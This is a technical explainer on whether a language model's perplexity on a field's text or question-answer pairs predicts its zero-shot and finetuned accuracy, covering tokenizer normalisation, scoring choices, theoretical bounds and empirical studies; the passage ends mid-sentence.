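# Perplexity on domain question-answer pairs as a predictor of zero-shot and finetuned performance

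## What is measured, and what is it meant to predict?

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a given text. It is lower when the model gives higher probability to the words that actually come next. Measuring it takes one pass of the model over existing text and leaves no output to grade, which appeals to anyone choosing a model for medicine, law or engineering. They want to know whether a model with low perplexity on the field's text, and especially on its questions together with their answers, will answer such questions correctly, either as it stands (zero-shot) or after further training on examples (finetuned).

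"Perplexity on domain data" can mean at least three different quantities. The performance it is meant to predict can also be defined in several ways, which can rank the same models differently.

### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A separate component, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into these tokens. Single bytes could also serve as tokens (a byte is a unit of computer storage, and a letter of plain English takes one), but byte sequences are much longer and take more computation to process. This is why fragments between a letter and a word in size are the dominant choice, as Meister explains in *TokEval* (2026). *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (Lee, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares raw bytes, which have a vocabulary of 256 entries, with the Llama 2 tokenizer, which has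 32,000.

Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its actual tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward to handle, so practitioners take logarithms and add them up. The average, with its sign flipped, is the negative log-likelihood per token, or loss:

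loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given tokens 1 to i−1)

Here N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

perplexity = exp(loss)

Loss is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms and in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms. Perplexity is the same either way, because it is e raised to the loss in nats or 2 raised to the loss in bits. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe these conventions, as implemented in their widely used testing library, in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. For a collection of documents, the library sums the loss over every token of every document before dividing, so longer documents count for more.

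According to *Mind the Gaps* (2026), a perplexity of k means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing uniformly among k tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Higher scores have no universal scale because they depend on the text and the tokenizer.

### Why the tokenizer matters

Suppose two models each give the phrase "myocardial infarction" a probability of 1/64. They predict it equally well, with a total loss of 6 bits, since 2⁶ = 64. The first model's tokenizer splits the phrase into 3 tokens, so its loss is 2 bits per token and its perplexity is 2² = 4. The second model's tokenizer splits it into 6 tokens, so its loss is 1 bit per token and its perplexity is 2¹ = 2. The second model looks twice as good by perplexity only because the same total loss is divided by more tokens.

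The remedy is to divide by a length that both models share. Bits per byte does this:

bits per byte = total loss in bits / B = (N/B) × log₂(perplexity)

B is the length of the text in bytes. "Myocardial infarction" has 21 bytes, counting the space, so both models score 6/21 = 0.286. Bits per character divides by the number of characters instead, and in plain English text the two values are equal.

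Differences between tokenizers are large enough in practice to reverse perplexity rankings. In an Alignment Forum post, Taylor and McCoy ran 18 models over WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so they measured perplexity on general running text. The Llama 3 tokenizer split the collection into 288,768 tokens and the Mixtral tokenizer split it into 328,704, which is 13.8% more. When Taylor and McCoy re-expressed every model's total loss per Llama 3 token, the perplexity of Mixtral 8x7B rose 21.6%, from 4.10 to 4.99. The perplexity of Gemma 3 27B rose only from 4.74 to 4.90, which moved it from behind Mixtral to slightly ahead.

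Bits per byte corrects for differences in how many tokens each tokenizer produces, but not for the tokenizer's effect on the probabilities a model learns. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) estimated how much more probability a model gives a string when the vocabulary includes it as a single token. In models with 850 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the gain was about 1 nat, which multiplies the probability by roughly 2.7. A tokenizer that keeps a field's technical terms whole could therefore lower a model's bits per byte on that field without necessarily improving its answers.

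Loss per byte can also mislead in comparisons between languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that a character in a script such as Khmer typically takes three bytes, while a Latin letter takes one. Dividing the same total loss by more bytes makes prediction look better. This doesn't affect comparisons between models on the same English exam, but a model's score on Khmer text can't be compared with its score on English.

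### Which tokens count

The formulas do not specify which tokens to include in the average. For example, a medical question might be "What is the medical term for a heart attack?", with the answer "myocardial infarction".

| Measure | What the model processes | Tokens scored |
|---|---|---|
| Text perplexity | "Myocardial infarction, commonly called a heart attack, occurs when part of the heart muscle loses its blood supply." | All of them |
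| Pair perplexity | "Question: What is the medical term for a heart attack? Answer: myocardial infarction" | All of them, including the question |
| Answer perplexity | The same question and answer | Only "myocardial infarction" |

Text perplexity is convenient because it needs no questions. But, as *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) points out, it averages over every token, including those unrelated to the field. In the sentence above, "commonly called a" counts just as the medical vocabulary does.

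Pair perplexity sounds closer to the task, but it is a weighted average of two rather different things:

pair loss = (question tokens × question loss + answer tokens × answer loss) / all tokens

Suppose a question has 12 tokens and its answer has 3. One model's total loss is 36 bits on the question and 6 on the answer. That is 42 bits over 15 tokens, or 2.8 bits per token, which gives a pair perplexity of about 7.0 and an answer perplexity of 4. Another model's loss is 30 bits on the question and 9 on the answer. Its pair perplexity is better, at about 6.1, but its answer perplexity is twice as high, at 8. The second model has the better pair perplexity only because it predicts the question's wording better. Pair perplexity mainly measures that skill when questions are long and answers short, as in most multiple-choice tests. When the answer is a long worked solution, pair perplexity depends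 more on how well the model predicts the answer.

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) used pair perplexity in this sense. It joined the questions and answers of PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, and of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured perplexity on each whole pair, as well as on running text. The study trained models partly to imitate the output probabilities of another model, and its results show that the choice of text can change which model looks better. In one run, the resulting model did 0.3% worse than an ordinarily trained one on text like its training data, but it did 1.6% better on text from other sources, and its accuracy on tests was 0.7% higher.

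Answer perplexity measures how well a model predicts the answer given the question, without scoring its prediction of the question itself. Studies differ in what text they count as the answer. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, scored the full wording of the correct option, in bits per byte, given the question. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) scored answer labels on Basque-language tests, with a few worked examples in the prompt, and scored correct and incorrect answers separately. Separate scores are useful because the probabilities a model assigns to right and wrong answers can rise together, in which case a lower answer perplexity may not lead to more correct choices.

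### Choosing the least perplexing option is not prediction

Researchers often test a model on multiple-choice questions by computing the probability of each option given the question and counting the most likely option as the model's choice, without asking it to write anything. This uses perplexity to score answers and is not evidence that perplexity predicts performance, though it can look like it. Biderman and colleagues describe this procedure and several ways to correct for length. Without a correction, short options have an advantage because every extra token adds to the total loss.

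Suppose the wrong option, "angina", has a total loss of 5 bits over 2 tokens, and the correct option, "myocardial infarction", has a total loss of 6 bits over 3. The model picks "angina" if options are ranked by total loss. Dividing each loss by the number of tokens gives 2.5 and 2 bits per token, so the model picks the correct answer. Choosing the option with the lowest loss per token is equivalent to choosing the one with the lowest perplexity.

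Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to running text in *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment*. They took 100 recent abstracts from the field, altered the findings in a copy of each, and counted a model as correct when the original had the lower perplexity. Their two best models scored between 88% and 92%, against about 77% for 30 human experts. These figures are accuracies derived from perplexity comparisons. We cannot tell from them whether a model with lower perplexity on wastewater research would do better on some other test of the subject.

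Testing whether perplexity predicts accuracy requires measuring both for each model, using questions whose outcomes the perplexity does not already determine. The two measurements are rarely fully separate. With multiple-choice accuracy of the kind just described, both depend on the probability of the correct option, so answer perplexity and accuracy agree to some extent by construction.

### The performance to predict

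Zero-shot accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right with no further training and no worked examples in the prompt. Few-shot accuracy is the share it gets right with a handful of worked examples in the prompt, still with no further training. Finetuned accuracy is the share it gets right after further training on examples of the task.

A model's zero-shot score can depend heavily on the prompt style. Biderman and colleagues tested several models zero-shot on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, with two common styles. In the cloze style, the model scores the wording of each option as a continuation of the question. In the other, the prompt lists the options and the model scores their letters. Mixtral 8x7B got 56.7% with the first style and 81.3% with the second. Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what guessing among four options would give. A model's text perplexity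 is the same in both cases, so it cannot predict both results equally well.

Test scores are also noisy. *Small LLMs* (2026) reported perplexity on general text corpora and accuracy on eight zero-shot tests, with a standard deviation for each test. The standard deviations ranged from 0.4 percentage points on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely ending to a passage, to 2.2 on OpenBookQA, a science test. A one-point gap between two models on OpenBookQA is therefore weak evidence that one is better, and weak evidence against a predictor that ranked them the other way.

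Finetuning also changes what perplexity is meant to predict. Some researchers argue for "train-before-test", in which every model gets the same task training before being compared. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) builds on earlier findings that model rankings often vary substantially between related tests, and that the rankings agree better when each model is finetuned first. If so, zero-shot accuracy partly reflects how familiar a model is with a kind of test, and a measure could predict accuracy before finetuning but not after, or the reverse. How much of the model is finetuned matters too. In *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026), which compared very small models, perplexity on held-out text agreed best with finetuned scores when only the final layer was finetuned.

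### Scoring a predictor

Perplexity on domain question-answer pairs serves here as a proxy metric, a measurement that takes little compute and is used to predict zero-shot and finetuned performance. Researchers evaluate proxy metrics in a few standard ways, and the results are easy to misread.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points of a plot fall on a straight line, from −1 to 1. Low perplexity should go with high accuracy, so a good result is close to −1, though many papers flip the sign. The correlation also depends on whether the plot uses loss or perplexity. For example, if three models have losses of 1, 2 and 3 nats and accuracies of 70%, 50% and 30%, the correlation between loss and accuracy is exactly −1. The same models have perplexities of 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and the correlation between perplexity and accuracy is −0.97.

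Measures based on rank do not have this problem, because taking the exponential never changes the order. Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks. Kendall's tau counts pairs. Let C be the number of model pairs that the proxy puts in the right order and D the number it puts in the wrong order. Then, if there are no ties:

tau = (C − D) / (C + D)

pairwise accuracy = C / (C + D) = (1 + tau) / 2

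*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) derives that tau equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so guessing gives a pairwise accuracy of 50% and a tau of 0.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 different text collections and tested whether the ranking of small models matched the ranking of larger ones. Their proxy was the small models' test accuracy, not perplexity. It ordered about 80% of the 300 pairs of collections correctly, or roughly 240 right and 60 wrong, which gives a tau of 0.6. One paper may therefore report "tau = 0.6" and another "80% of decisions correct" for the same result. A tau of 0.2 means that four pairs in ten are in the wrong order.

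All of these measure the order or shape of a relationship. A forecast of an actual score, such as 62% for a larger model, has to be tested differently, by the gap between the predicted and observed scores.

### Five kinds of comparison

A correlation also depends on what varies between the points on the plot. Perplexity may have to sort out any of the following:

- **Models from different developers.** Tokenizer, design, training text and later training can all differ. Some are base models, which have learned only to predict text, and others are instruction-tuned, with further training to follow requests. Someone choosing a model off the shelf faces this comparison.
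- **Sizes of one design.** The tokenizer is normally the same and the training text often is, so raw perplexities are comparable.
- **Checkpoints of one model.** These are copies that developers save in the course of training, and they differ in how much training has taken place.
- **Training corpora.** Design and size stay fixed while the training text changes, as in the 25 collections of Magnusson and colleagues.
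- **Datasets for one model.** The model stays fixed and the text changes, usually because someone wants to know which dataset to finetune it on.

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. Comparing models of different sizes is probably the easiest case. Taylor and McCoy found that, across the 13 models of conventional design in their sample, ten times as many parameters went with about half the perplexity after correction for tokenizers (R² = 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit). Over a wide range of sizes, perplexity therefore mostly tracks size, and it will correlate with anything else that improves as models grow. That correlation does not show that perplexity can separate two models of equal size.

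Models from different developers are harder to rank by loss. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, separately from comparisons between corpora and along a training run. They ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by loss on general web text with no questions marked out, and compared that ranking with the models' accuracy on six difficult benchmarks. The average Spearman correlation was only 0.36, with the sign set so that 1 means perfect agreement.

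When perplexity is used to compare finetuning datasets for one model, it is uncertain whether lower perplexity predicts better or worse performance, because the model may have little left to learn from a dataset it already predicts almost perfectly. *TuneAhead* (2026) computes a fixed model's perplexity on each candidate dataset and uses it, with other features, to predict how finetuning will turn out. High perplexity means that the data is unlike what the model was trained on before. *TuneAhead* reports that such datasets typically lead to steeper early improvement but also more volatile training.

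## Why should lower perplexity mean more correct answers, and when need it not?

A model's perplexity and its answers both depend on the probabilities it assigns to tokens. A model that predicted a field's text perfectly would give each possible continuation of a question the probability it has in that field's writing. The correct answer would therefore be the most probable one wherever most writers answer the question correctly. Real models predict imperfectly, and how much accuracy they lose depends on which tokens they predict badly and which alternatives receive the probability those tokens should have had.

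### The case for the link

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, start from a well-known property of the loss: its average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, and only then. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, divide the average loss into two parts:

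average loss = entropy + excess entropy

Entropy is the uncertainty of the text itself, which no model can remove because writers can often choose among several good next words. Excess entropy comes from the model's own errors. It is the average of log(p/q), where p is the true probability of the next word and q is the probability the model assigns to it.

Arora and Goyal argue that a model's wrong answers come from its excess loss, the part above the entropy of the text. They use the classic example "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A human reader is certain who feared violence, so the entropy of that answer is zero. A model that splits its probability evenly between the councilmen and the demonstrators has a loss of log 2, or 0.69 nats, all of it excess. Ambiguous pronouns are common in English, so a model that cannot resolve them will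 also predict much of the surrounding text badly. Training that lowers the loss should therefore remove such errors.

This division also explains why small differences in loss can matter. In the formula that describes DeepMind's Chinchilla models, entropy accounts for 1.61 nats of loss per token, and increasing both parameters and training text tenfold roughly halves the rest. A fall from 1.81 to 1.71 nats halves the excess over entropy, though it reduces total loss by less than 6%.

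Arora and Goyal also prove that if the excess entropy at some point in a text is ε nats, the probability of a wrong answer to a certain two-way question about the next word is at most √(2ε). An excess of 0.02 nats gives a bound of 20%, and halving that bound requires cutting the excess to 0.005 nats. The question in the theorem is artificial, since it asks which of two long lists contains the next word. For realistic questions, Arora and Goyal assume that the average loss on the questions stays within a small factor, such as 1.1, of the excess entropy on the text. Someone choosing a medical model would want this assumption established, but the theory doesn't prove it.

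Researchers also cannot compute the excess from the text alone, because they would need to know how predictable the text is to people. If two models process the same text, the entropy is the same for both, so the difference in their loss is a difference in excess. But a single model's lower perplexity on law than on medicine may only mean that legal writing is more repetitive.

Saunshi and colleagues prove a related bound for text classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They treat the task as completing a sentence: after the review and the words "This movie is", a classifier can compare the probabilities of "good" and "bad". Their bound is:

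classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

Here τ is the loss that would remain even with the true probabilities, B limits the weight that the classifier can put on any one word, ε is the model's average excess over all its text, and γ measures how much of that text the task represents. If film reviews make up 0.1% of the text, the whole excess could fall on them, making their excess 1,000 times the average. With B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.14 when γ = 1 and about 4.5 when γ = 0.001, which is too large to guarantee anything. Saunshi and colleagues note that real errors are probably spread more evenly than in this worst case.

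The bound gives a good theoretical reason to measure perplexity on a field's own questions and answers. The average loss on general text can be low even when the loss on the few passages that matter is high. If the scored text is the same kind as the test, γ is 1 and this difference disappears.

Saunshi and colleagues also checked that next-word probabilities contain the answers to such tasks. They trained a simple classifier on a small GPT-2 model's probabilities for at most 30 chosen words. The classifier labelled 82.6% of film-review sentences correctly, compared with 91.4% after finetuning the whole model. These figures come from one model, so they support the idea of answering by completion more than they support the bound.

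Even a perfect predictor of a field's text would reproduce the text's errors and gaps. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that models that predict text well should generate some false statements, even under ideal conditions. This result applies to freely generated text and does not prevent a model from giving the correct option the highest probability in a four-choice question.

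### From the loss on the right answer to a correct choice

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, follow the calculation that turns the loss on a correct option into a mark on a multiple-choice test. For a single question it has four steps:

1. Compute the loss L on the correct option, given the question.
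2. Convert it to a probability: p(correct) = exp(−L).
3. Divide by the total probability of all the options: share(correct) = p(correct) / Σ p(option).
4. Count the question as correct if the correct option has the largest share.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely each quantity correlated with training compute, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They calculated a separate correlation for each question across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, the correlation for the loss in step 1 was stronger than 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. Step 2 left the rank correlations unchanged. After step 3, only about 40% of the questions still had a correlation that strong, and step 4 lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

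These correlations are with computation, not perplexity. But the answer loss followed computation closely, so any measure that loses its correlation with computation must also largely lose its correlation with the answer loss. Schaeffer and colleagues also compared steps 2 and 3 directly on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, and on a physics test. They found that almost any probability of the correct option could occur with almost any share.

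Step 3 weakens the link between perplexity and accuracy because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which the answer loss doesn't include. Suppose the correct option has a probability of 0.4. If the other 0.6 is divided evenly among three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model is right. If 0.5 of it goes to a single wrong option, the model is wrong. The answer loss is 0.92 nats in both cases.

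Step 4 then discards the size of the lead, so an option that wins by 0.01 counts as much as one that wins by 0.9. This rounding is not the main problem. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced step 4 with the Brier score, which keeps the size of the lead by adding up the squared errors in the shares, the correlations stayed close to their level after step 3, well below those for the loss.

Moving probability from one wrong option to another leaves the answer loss unchanged but can change which option the model chooses, so the wrong options' probabilities do not average out over a large test. On several benchmarks, the probabilities of right and wrong options rose together as computation increased, probably because a better model learns what sort of answer the question requires, such as the name of a bone, and gives every option of that sort a higher probability. But at any given probability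 of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude. Forecasting accuracy from the answer loss therefore also requires estimating how the wrong options' probabilities vary with the right option's.

At very low perplexities there is nonetheless a guarantee. Take answers of one token. A model can choose wrongly only if some other option is at least as probable as the correct one, in which case the correct one has a probability of at most 1/2 and a loss of at least 1 bit. Every wrong choice thus adds 1 bit or more to the total, which gives:

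share of questions answered wrongly ≤ average answer loss in bits

An answer perplexity of 1.1 is a loss of 0.14 bits, so accuracy must be at least 86%. At a perplexity of 2, the loss is 1 bit and this lower bound falls to zero. A high perplexity does not guarantee low accuracy, because the model still picks a correct option with a probability of 0.001 if each wrong one has 0.0005.

### Two models that perplexity puts in the wrong order

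Between these extremes, perplexity can rank two models exactly backwards. Suppose two models take a test with four options per question and one-token answers, and each model has the same probabilities on every question:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Probability of all other tokens | 0.05 | 0.50 |
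| Answer perplexity | 2.5 | 5 |
| Right option's share of the four | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy | 0% | 100% |

Model A has half the perplexity of model B but gets every question wrong. Model A also gives the right option a slightly larger share of the probability than model B does. The difference in accuracy shows up only when we compare the right option with the most probable wrong one.

Model B has high perplexity because it gives half its probability to other ways of starting the answer, such as "the" or a synonym. These tokens are not among the options, so they don't affect its test score. Perplexity rises with uncertainty about wording as well as facts, but only uncertainty about facts lowers the score on this kind of test.

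The result also depends on the test format. If model B had to write its answer freely, always producing its most probable token, it would be right only when no token outside the options had a probability above 0.20. Model B could therefore score 100% on the multiple-choice test and 0% on the written one with the same probabilities.

Real models do not repeat one pattern on every question, so a complete reversal is unlikely. A partial reversal can happen when two models differ more in their familiarity with a test's wording than in their knowledge. For instance, a model trained on many exam papers could have a lower answer perplexity than a model trained on textbooks but answer fewer questions correctly.

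### What happens in compressed models

Compressing a model can likewise raise perplexity without changing accuracy. This happens when compression makes every answer option less probable by about the same factor, so the model still picks the same options. Its choices may change if compression affects some options more than others.

*Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (Xu, 2026) tested compressed models from two open families, Qwen3 (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (270 million to 27 billion). Xu used four variants of low-rank compression, which replaces a large table of weights with the product of two smaller ones. Xu varied how severely the models were compressed and which parts were affected, collecting 48 to 60 data points for each variant. Xu measured perplexity on WikiText-2 and accuracy on six tests, so the text scored for perplexity contained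 no questions from the tests.

The correlation between perplexity and accuracy varied widely. Xu gives it as a positive number, and a higher value means a closer link:

| Test | What the model scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Full wording of 4 endings | 0.77 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | Full wording of 2 options | 0.75 |
| ARC Easy | Full wording of 4 options | 0.68 |
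| ARC Challenge | Full wording of 4 options | 0.62 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | Full wording, with easy cues removed | 0.45 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | One token | 0.20 |

Xu offers three explanations. First, scoring the full wording of an option adds up losses over many tokens, much as perplexity does, whereas scoring a BoolQ answer depends on one token. Second, WinoGrande was filtered to remove items in which superficial word statistics pointed to the answer, so fluent prediction helps less. Third, the correct answer in HellaSwag is a natural continuation of the text, while in BoolQ it depends on information in a passage, and "yes" and "no" are equally fluent.

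All three are plausible, but six tests are too few to separate them, because BoolQ differs from HellaSwag in both scoring and subject. The number of options does not explain the pattern, since PIQA and BoolQ both have two but their correlations are 0.75 and 0.20. The weak correlations appeared even though the models varied widely in quality, which usually strengthens a correlation. Perplexity would probably be even less useful for separating lightly compressed models on BoolQ.

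Another result suggests that compression affects accuracy and perplexity differently. Xu tried to predict the damage from the weights alone. On held-out cases, the best variant's predictions of overall accuracy had a correlation of 0.77 with the real values, while the best correlation for WikiText-2 perplexity was 0.09.

### How confidence distorts the comparison

The wrong options are not the only source of misranking. Perplexity also depends on how confident a model is when it is wrong, and a few confident mistakes can outweigh many correct answers. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, work this out for a simplified model that chooses between two answers and always gives its choice the same probability, c. If its accuracy is a, then:

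answer loss = −a × log(c) − (1 − a) × log(1 − c)

Three models with different values of a and c illustrate the effect:

| Confidence (c) | Accuracy (a) | Answer loss (nats) | Answer perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 0.592 | 1.81 |
| 80% | 75% | 0.570 | 1.77 |
| 99% | 85% | 0.699 | 2.01 |

The least accurate model has the lowest perplexity, and the most accurate has the highest. Each mistake adds 4.6 nats to the total loss of the model with 99% confidence, compared with 0.9 for the model with 60% confidence. A model with 99% confidence would need to be 87.3% accurate to match the first model's perplexity.

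Veličković and colleagues plot this required accuracy as "iso-perplexity curves", lines along which perplexity stays constant while confidence and accuracy change. For a model that is right half the time, many increases in confidence require accuracy to rise by more than 5 to 10 percentage points before perplexity improves. A completely confident model must be completely accurate, because a single mistake assigns zero probability to the truth and makes the loss infinite. In places, the curves slope the other way. If a model is accurate but underconfident, greater confidence can lower its perplexity even when its accuracy falls, as in the second row of the table.

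Temperature is a number that divides a model's raw scores before they become probabilities. Raising it above 1 makes the probabilities more even but keeps their order, so the model's confidence changes while its answers stay the same. At a temperature of 2, the third model's confidence falls from 99% to about 91% and its perplexity falls from 2.01 to 1.55, the lowest of the three. Fitting a temperature for each model on a few question-answer pairs would probably remove much of this distortion.

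The problem is most likely to arise when comparing base models with instruction-tuned ones. Training on text prediction tends to produce calibrated models, meaning that answers with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives this tendency from the training loss and reprints OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning. Later training with other objectives can worsen calibration. An instruction-tuned model may therefore have a higher answer perplexity than its base model and still answer more questions correctly.

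Veličković and colleagues tested how often such reversals happen in a small experiment on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. They trained a transformer on strings of up to 16 bits for 5,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, the correlation between log-perplexity and accuracy was −0.94, so perplexity ranked the checkpoints well. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, meaning that checkpoints with higher perplexity tended to be more accurate. The most accurate checkpoint on these longer strings had one of the worst perplexities and was among the most confident.

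The experiment is relevant to short answers because its answer is a single bit. But it tests one model on an artificial task, and transformers are known to perform poorly on that task when the input length is new. It shows that the relationship can reverse on unfamiliar material, but not how often this happens with medical or legal questions. The risk should be greater in a specialised field that was rare in the training text.

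### Long texts can hide wrong answers

Perplexity is an average, and in a long enough text one decisive mistake barely affects it. Veličković and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for copying. The model receives a string of bits and must reproduce it. Suppose there is an endless string whose every beginning, however long, the model copies correctly, giving each bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. Then, for any margin ε above zero and every sufficiently large length, there is another string of that length that the model copies wrongly, with:

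log-perplexity < −log(1 − γ) + ε

If the model copies the first string with complete certainty, γ is zero, and the perplexity of the wrongly copied strings approaches 1, the score of a perfect predictor.

The proof relies on a result from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) that changing a small enough fraction of the tokens in a long input hardly changes a transformer's output probabilities. A model that copies a very long string correctly will therefore still output the original string after one bit of the input is flipped. It gets that bit wrong, but the loss on it is divided by the length of the whole string. For example, if the model gave the bit's true value a probability of 0.001, the loss on that bit is 6.9 nats. In a string of 1,000 bits, with the rest copied with near certainty, the average loss is 0.0069 nats and the perplexity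 is 1.007.

The theorem assumes that the numbers encoding each token's position stay within fixed limits, as they do in most current models. It also assumes that the model always outputs its most probable bit, that no probability falls below some fixed minimum, and that there is a string the model copies confidently at every length. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* mentions that the theorem's conclusion might not hold if the model can write intermediate steps whose number grows with the input.

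Veličković and colleagues used a small transformer and Google's Gemma 3 4B to compare a string of zeros with the same string ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, their log-perplexities converged, while the probability of producing the final 1 fell sharply. The results for Gemma were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

The theorem has little direct relevance to answers of a few tokens, because the loss from a mistake is averaged over so few of them. If a model's most probable token is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 1/2, so its loss is at least 0.69 nats. The perplexity on that question is then at least 2 if the answer has one token and at least 1.26 if it has three, which is still easy to distinguish from 1.

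Long questions dilute the answer's effect on pair perplexity. Suppose a case description of 147 tokens is followed by a three-token diagnosis. One model gives the diagnosis a probability of 74%, a total loss of 0.3 nats, and another gives it 5%, a total loss of 3 nats. Spread over 150 tokens, the gap is 0.018 nats per token, so the pair perplexities differ by less than 2% if the models predict the description equally well. Answer perplexity avoids this dilution when answers are short, but not in long worked solutions, where one wrong digit among hundreds of predictable tokens can make the final answer wrong.

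### Does the difference come from the tokens that matter?

Whether this dilution affects a particular comparison depends on which tokens produce the difference in perplexity. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) examined this token by token in four base models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. It used pairs of prompts that differ only in a few "pivotal" tokens or their order. In one pair, both prompts contain the sentences "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", and each prompt labels one as grammatical and the other as ungrammatical. A model is correct if the prompt with the right labels has the lower perplexity.

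If models make these judgements for the expected reason, the pivotal tokens should account for most of the difference in perplexity between the prompts. They did on DUST, a set of ambiguous sentences and their unambiguous counterparts. On two grammar and meaning tasks from the BLiMP collection, and on a task about stereotypes, they accounted for at most about half. In the stereotype task, part of the difference came from the full stops. Accuracy was not correlated with the pivotal tokens' share, so a model could do well on a task even when much of the difference came from other tokens.

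The "half" is less striking than it sounds, for three reasons. Even in a control task with nonsense words, where the one real word should explain everything, the share reached only about 0.6. The measure is an average over the pivotal tokens, so if two tokens together explained the whole difference, their average would be at most 0.5. Prins and colleagues also compare 1/p for each token instead of its logarithm, which gives great weight to improbable tokens. A rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.002 lowers 1/p by 500, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers it by only 8.9, even though the second rise reduces the loss about three times as much.

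The study contains no domain test questions and answers, but anyone comparing two models on such a test can do the same check by listing the loss on each token and seeing which tokens account for the gap. Some tokens in the correct answer matter more than others. Once a model has the word "myocardial", "infarction" is nearly certain, so almost all the useful information is in the first word. If the reference answer is a full sentence, such as "The most likely diagnosis is myocardial infarction", a model can lower its answer perplexity considerably by predicting the first five words well, even though those words would be the same for any other diagnosis.

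## Does perplexity on a field's text rank different developers' models correctly?

Perplexity on a field's text mostly ranks different developers' base models correctly for models released up to early 2024, as long as the text comes from the same field as the test. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence, a comparison of 31 models. It scored running text without marking out questions, so its results concern text perplexity. Newer models fit the pattern less closely, and some of the original agreement probably exists only because larger models tend to be better at everything.

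### A nearly straight line

The 31 models had between 1.3 and 72 billion parameters. Nineteen were general-purpose models from developers such as Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, nine were specialised for code and three for mathematics. Huang and colleagues tested them in three areas and collected recent text to match each one:

| Area | Text scored | Tests | Correlation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
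| Knowledge and common sense | 131 million characters of web pages | TriviaQA, Natural Questions, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU | −0.935 | 1.9 points |
| Coding | 98 million characters of code, mainly Python, from GitHub | HumanEval, MBPP, DS-1000 | −0.937 | 4.0 points |
| Mathematics | 101 million characters of mathematics papers | GSM8K, MATH, SAT-Math, the mathematics part of MMLU | −0.953 | 3.1 points |

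The correlation is between a model's bits per character on the text and its average test score. The typical error is the root-mean-square gap between the models' scores and the best-fitting straight line. Across all three areas, the correlation averages −0.93 and the error averages 3.1 points. "Compression" in the paper's title refers to bits per character, since a model with a lower loss on a text can be used to store that text in fewer bits.

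Huang and colleagues made the comparison fairer in two ways. They scored the models in bits per character, so the scores did not depend on how many tokens each tokenizer split the text into. They also gave every model at most 1,900 tokens of context, because a longer context makes text easier to predict but would not have helped on these tests, whose questions were short.

By design, the scored text contained none of the test questions, and on eight of the twelve tests the models had to write their answers. The correlation is therefore not built into the method, as it partly is when researchers compare answer perplexity with multiple-choice accuracy. Some of the strongest correlations came from the written-answer tests, including −0.951 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The weakest was −0.881 on HellaSwag, where the models averaged more than 80%, which left little room for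 their scores to differ.

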